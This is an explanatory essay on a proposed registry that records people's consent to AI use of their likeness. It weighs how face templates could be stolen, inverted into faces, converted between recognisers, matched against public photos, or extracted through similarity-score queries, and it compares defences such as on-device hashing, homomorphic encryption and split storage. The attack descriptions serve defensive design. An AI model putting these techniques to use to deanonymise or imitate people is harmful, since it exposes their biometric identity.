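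According to *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU for AI systems* (Newman, 2026), the registry would create timestamped records of people's consent and of later uses of their identity. Those records would help Anna prove that a company had ignored her. They would also reveal when people became worried about being imitated and which companies had asked about them, so the registry would have to protect these records as carefully as the list itself.

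### A list of names cannot recognise a photo

The form Gizmodo describes asks for no photograph or voice recording, and the Foundation's home page does not mention storing faces. As described, the registry is a list of names and links. It can help when a user types a name or when a crawler collects a portrait captioned with a name. Recording a person's profession might distinguish the basketball player Michael Jordan from the researcher, but only if the prompt makes clear which one the user means.

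If Mark uploads a photo of Anna without a name, the service has nothing to look up. To recognise her, the registry would need at least one template of her face, and probably several as she aged. Every service would also need to use the same face recogniser, or convert its templates into a common form, because two recognisers usually give the same face different lists of numbers.

The registry could send the templates to every company or do the matching itself. If it sent them to fifty companies, there would be fifty copies that somebody could steal, and deleting Anna's template would mean deleting it from all of them. If the registry did the matching, it would keep one copy, but it would receive a face, or a template computed from it, every time somebody uploaded a photo to any of the fifty services.

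Leaving templates out does not remove the danger entirely. A website or social media account that identifies Anna probably shows her face, so anyone who obtained the list could follow the links and compute the templates. The risk depends on who can see the entries. RSL Media's *About RSL*, an early description, called the registry a "verified public database" that AI platforms could query. If Anna's entry were public and marked "prohibited", Mark could learn what she wanted without attacking anything.

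### Drawing a face from its template

A program can learn to turn a face template, a list of 512 numbers, back into a face. Companies sometimes present templates as a safe substitute for photos because the numbers do not look like a person. To build such a program, an attacker collects public photos of other people, runs a recogniser on them to get a template for each, and trains a generator to draw the photo that goes with each template. The attacker then gives the generator a stolen template, and it draws a face from it.

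In 2018, Guangcan Mai and colleagues tested such an attack in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. At a cut-off that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, 95 per cent of the reconstructed faces matched the photo behind the template, and 58 per cent matched a different photo of the same person. The second figure better reflects the risk of a break-in, since the attacker would have to fool a system that held a different photo.

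Arc2Face, the generator that PIU edits, draws people from ArcFace templates. In PIU's tests, a face recogniser scored Arc2Face's unedited pictures of a person almost as high for similarity as that person's own closest-matching photos. A high score does not prove that a friend would recognise the picture, especially if the generator learned from a similar recogniser. Still, a leaked list of ArcFace templates would give forgers the input they need to depict people who had asked not to be depicted.

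Keeping the recogniser secret would offer little protection. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White et al., 2022) found that a rotation or other linear transformation can convert one recogniser's templates into another's with little loss of accuracy. If each template is a list of 512 numbers, an attacker can calculate a unique linear conversion from 512 people whose templates are known in both systems and are linearly independent. More pairs of templates would help offset measurement errors, but a large leak would probably include plenty of people whose photos are already public.

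Removing the names would not make the list anonymous either. Suppose thieves stole ten million unnamed templates and compared them with 100 million named public photos. That would take $10^{15}$ comparisons, or about 14 hours on a graphics card that does ten trillion multiplications a second. At a false match rate of one in a billion, they would get about a million wrong matches. If half the people on the list appeared in the photos and the recogniser found them all, the thieves would also get five million right matches, so about five in six matches would be correct.

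Anna cannot change her face the way she can change a stolen password. The registry could alter its templates with a new secret transformation so that stolen copies no longer worked in its system. Thieves could still use those copies to draw Anna or find her photos elsewhere. Grother's 2004 portrait still matched photos of him taken 17 years later, so a stolen template could remain useful for decades. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

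### New uses for an old list

A registry's operator may also find another use for the data. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI* (2025) relays a CNBC report in which experts warned that Google's privacy policy would let the company train AI on the biometric data of people who enrolled in YouTube's tool. YouTube replied that it had never used the data that way and had no plan to change the policy, but was considering clearer wording inside the tool. Both claims may be true, since the experts described what the policy permits and YouTube described its practice. Someone deciding whether to enrol for many years has more reason to worry about what the policy permits.

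Governments can change the purpose of a database too. The European Union created Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to process asylum claims. Since 2015 police have been able to search it when investigating serious crimes. A registry holding face templates of ten million people would be just as useful to the police, who could search it for the closest match to a photo of an unknown suspect. People who joined to avoid being copied would become easier to identify. Police could not run this search on a registry with no faces, which is a good reason not to collect them unless services have agreed to use them.

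An operator that collapses may have to sell its data. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it sold its customers' genetic data along with the rest of the business. The Foundation is a nonprofit, which removes some commercial pressure, but it would still need money to protect a list of faces for as long as companies release new models. Shutting the registry down would be safer for the data but would end everyone's protection.

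### Entries that nobody should trust

A false entry can do more damage than a missing one. If Mark registers as Anna and chooses "allowed", every service that trusts the registry will treat his pictures of her as authorised, and he could cite the entry in his defence when she complains. If services use face templates to decide who may use a face, he could also enrol her photo under an invented name and choose "prohibited". She would then be unable to use her own face until she proved it was hers.

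Checking identity documents prevents most of this, but it creates another store of sensitive data. Entrust, which checks identities for other businesses, compares the face on a document with a new photo or video. Its policy lets it use face data to recognise people it has checked before. In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained identity-document photos of about 70,000 users. A registry that kept no faces could therefore still expose its applicants' faces through the company that checked their identities.

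Separating identity checks from the running of the registry limits the damage a leak could do. IANA, which manages the internet's top-level domain names, leaves identity checks to an outside company, according to its *Identity Verification for Root Zone Management*. A likeness registry could do the same and receive only a signed statement that the applicant is who she claims to be. The contractor could then delete her documents. But if somebody later disputed the entry, neither organisation would have the original evidence, and the applicant would have to prove her identity again.

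An entry can also be genuine without being freely chosen. Venable warns that companies that control distribution could make jobs or licences depend on broad permission for AI use. A studio might demand that a young actor set her status to "allowed" before it hires her. The registry would record the change accurately, and every AI service would treat it as consent. Separate settings for each project, each with an end date, would reduce the harm but make the terms harder for software to interpret.

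### What European and Illinois law require

In the European Union, a face template computed to identify someone is biometric data, though a photo is not always. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing such data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority relied on this rule when it ordered the face-search company Clearview AI to delete the template of Matthias Marx, a German who had complained. A registry could lawfully store Anna's template if she explicitly agreed to that use and the registry met the GDPR's other rules on security, retention and reuse for new purposes.

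The people she does not know are a bigger legal problem. To find Anna among uploaded photos, a service has to compute templates for everyone else in them without their consent. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices consider a similar case, in which a hotel wants its cameras to recognise important guests who have all consented to enrol. The Board concluded that the system would be unlawful unless all the other guests it scanned had consented too.

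Discarding templates that match nobody, as YouTube says it does, makes a breach less harmful, but by the Board's reasoning the service still needs consent. It could ask the uploader, but Mark cannot consent for Anna or the strangers behind her. A parliament could write a specific exception for likeness protection, since Article 9 allows processing in the substantial public interest if a law provides suitable safeguards. Without such an exception, an opt-out registry that scans every uploaded face would have a weak legal basis in Europe.

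Illinois has the best-known American law of this kind, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry but not photographs, according to Vouched's *biometric policy*. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and get their written release. It may not sell the data. People can sue without proving a financial loss and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a lawsuit over its photo-tagging feature.

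A registry that carelessly enrolled 100,000 Illinois residents without the right paperwork could owe $1,000 to each, or $100 million in total. It is less clear whether it would be liable to people it scanned but did not enrol. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account but appeared in friends' photos. The court found that the numbers Facebook computed from his face could not identify him, so the Illinois law did not cover them. A likeness matcher that immediately discarded the same kind of data might be able to use that defence, but the defence would be weaker for one that kept the data for later searches.

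The Illinois law also conflicts with a permanent opt-out. A company must destroy biometric data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company if that comes sooner. A woman who enrolled once and never came back could lose her protection after three years, even if a new model had since learned to generate her face. The registry could ask everyone to renew, but people change email addresses and ignore messages. Keeping her name without her template would comply more easily, but the registry could no longer recognise her in an uploaded photo.

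### Two earlier lists

Clearview AI collected billions of photos from the web and sold police a search engine for faces. People who wanted to be left out had to send the company a photo so that it could find their other pictures. It also needed a way to recognise them later, because its crawler might collect new pictures after it deleted the old ones. Under the 2022 settlement of a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, Illinois residents could upload a photo to block their faces from search results, and Clearview had to spend $50,000 on online advertisements to tell them about this option.

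A likeness registry would face the same difficulty even if its operator were more trustworthy, because it would need a record of Anna's face in order to leave her alone. But Clearview already held pictures of many of the people who wrote to it, while an AI company whose model cannot draw Anna from her name may have no template of her until she enrols.

The other precedent concerns email. In 2003 the United States opened its Do Not Call Registry, which telemarketers must check before phoning people. Congress then asked the Federal Trade Commission to plan a similar list for email. The Commission advised against it in a 2004 report, *National Do Not Email Registry*. It found that spammers would probably use the list to learn which addresses were real, which might increase spam, and that the Commission would be largely powerless to catch them without a reliable way to establish who had sent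 an email.

A telephone list is less useful to a dishonest caller, who can dial numbers at random. A list of faces resembles the email list because it would confirm who cares about being copied and would contain what a forger needs to copy them. The comparison is weaker if only approved companies can search the registry through their own accounts, because its operator could then trace misuse and cut off access. The Commission objected partly because it could not identify the abusers. Controlled access would solve that problem for companies, but not for someone who has already stolen the list.

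### Hashes made on the person's own device

A safer registry would store data that helps a service find the material without revealing it. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL launched in 2021, does this for intimate pictures shared without consent. An adult selects the picture on her phone or computer, where a program calculates its hash. Only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes it to participating companies, which compare it with hashes of the pictures on their own sites.

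For photos, StopNCII uses PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Facebook developed. PDQ shrinks the picture, converts it into broad patterns of light and dark, and records whether each pattern is stronger or weaker than the median. Resaving a picture as a JPEG changes only a few bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, and a difference of 31 or fewer normally counts as a match. PDQ therefore tolerates small changes, unlike a cryptographic hash, but heavy cropping can defeat it.

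A PDQ hash takes 32 bytes, and a computer can compare millions of them a second. But anyone who has both the picture and the list of hashes can check whether the picture was reported. Hashes that tolerate changes to a picture can also reveal roughly what it looks like. In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Anish Athalye trained a neural network to recover blurred thumbnails from PhotoDNA, an older hash from Microsoft. PDQ stores less than a quarter as many bits, which should leave less to recover.

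Like the fingerprints in the NO FAKES Act, StopNCII's hashes can find copies of a picture Anna already has, but they can't find new fakes. The hashes protect her privacy better, though, because the picture never leaves her device.

Hashing her face template does not solve the problem. A cryptographic hash would never match, because two photos of Anna never give the same template. A tolerant hash would give similar faces similar hashes, but an attacker could then generate faces, hash them and keep adjusting the one whose hash was closest to the stored one. Names are fixed, so a cryptographic hash can match them, but they are easy to guess. An attacker can hash ten million likely names in well under a second and see which ones appear on the list.

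### Matching encrypted templates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Anna's phone would compute her template and encrypt it before sending it to the registry. When Mark uploaded a photo, the image service would multiply the encrypted numbers by those from his photo and add the results to get an encrypted similarity score, which only the holder of the secret key could read. The service would never see Anna's template, and a thief who stole the encrypted list without the key would get nothing useful.

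Vishnu Boddeti tested this in *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018). Each encrypted template took up 16 kilobytes, about eight times as much as an ordinary one, and each comparison took a hundredth of a second. At that speed, checking one photo against ten million people would take 28 hours. Two years later, Joshua Engelsma, Anil Jain and Boddeti compressed the templates and processed many at once. Their method, HERS, searched 100 million encrypted entries in 500 seconds.

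If HERS's search time is proportional to the length of the list, a search of ten million entries takes 50 seconds. A service that receives a million faces a day would need about 580 machines like the team's, running around the clock. Without encryption, one graphics card could do the whole day's comparisons in under nine minutes. Newer hardware would narrow the gap, but a small company could not easily afford an encrypted search for every upload. Users would also notice a 50-second wait.

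Anyone who has both the key and a copy of the list can decrypt all of it. The registry should therefore keep the list and the key with different organisations, or divide the key among several. Human Passport's *Why your privacy matters to us* describes the second approach, threshold cryptography, in which independent operators each hold part of a key and none can use it alone. Human Passport uses this for some operations in a system that checks whether users are eligible for a service. The approach would suit a likeness registry, provided the operators really are independent.

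### Splitting a template between two operators

Split storage divides each template between two operators instead of encrypting the list under one key. For example, Anna's template (0.6, 0.8) can be written as (6, 8) to avoid decimals. Her phone picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 731 and 254, and sends them to operator B. The phone then subtracts them from her template, adds 1,000 to any negative result, and sends the answer, (275, 754), to operator A. Each operator's pair looks random on its own.

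Now a service uploads a face with the template (0.8, 0.6), or (8, 6). Each operator multiplies its numbers by those of the uploaded face, adds them up and keeps the last three digits:

$$\text{A: } 275\times 8+754\times 6=6724\rightarrow 724$$

$$\text{B: } 731\times 8+254\times 6=7372\rightarrow 372$$

The results add up to 1,096, and the last three digits, 096, stand for a similarity of 0.96. A direct comparison gives the same value, but here neither operator saw Anna's template. Both operators do see the uploaded face in this simple version. The service can hide the face too by splitting it in the same way, but the operators then have to exchange extra messages to do the multiplication.

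*Large-Scale MPC* (2024), by Remco Bloemen, Daniel Kales and colleagues, reports a version of this arrangement that compared more than a million eye scans a second on a single processor core, while hiding both the new scan and the stored ones. If faces ran at the same rate, searching ten million people would take one core ten seconds, and a million uploads a day would keep about 116 cores busy at each operator. Face templates have a different form from eye scans, so the actual computing time could be several times higher or lower.

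The protection fails if the operators combine their shares. They might do so secretly, after one company buys the other, or under a court order. Choosing operators in different countries makes this harder, though it also gives more governments a reason to make demands.

| Design | What it hides | Approximate cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image hash made on the device | The reported picture | 32 bytes per picture | Misses new pictures of the same face |
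| Encrypted templates | Templates from the service that searches them | 50 seconds to search ten million people, at HERS's speed | The key holder can decrypt a copy of the list |
| Templates split between operators | Templates from each operator alone | 10 seconds on one core to search ten million people, at the eye-scan speed | Operators who cooperate can rebuild the list |

### What the answers give away

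Encryption and splitting protect the stored templates, but a search that returns exact similarity scores can still reveal them. In the example, someone who submits (1, 0) learns that Anna's first number is 0.6, and someone who submits (0, 1) learns that the second is 0.8. With real templates, 512 scores from known, independent faces give 512 equations for 512 unknown numbers, which a laptop can solve instantly. The system must therefore reveal only whether a score exceeds the cut-off. An attacker could still learn something by repeatedly adjusting a face until the answer changed, so the registry also needs to limit searches.

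Mark can still learn from a bare yes or no whether Anna is enrolled, just as he can from a refused upload. Encryption also doesn't reduce false matches. If an unencrypted matcher mistakes Anna's cousin for her, an accurate encrypted version will make the same mistake, and nobody will be able to inspect the template to see why. The service must still turn every uploaded face into a template, so European consent rules still apply to people who never enrolled.

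People who agree to appear in AI pictures do not need to be on a central list that could be stolen. Carla could keep her face template and a signed permission on her phone, which could confirm that an uploaded photo shows her when she wants to use it. Anna's refusal cannot work that way, because the service has to recognise her when Mark uploads her photo, without access to her phone.
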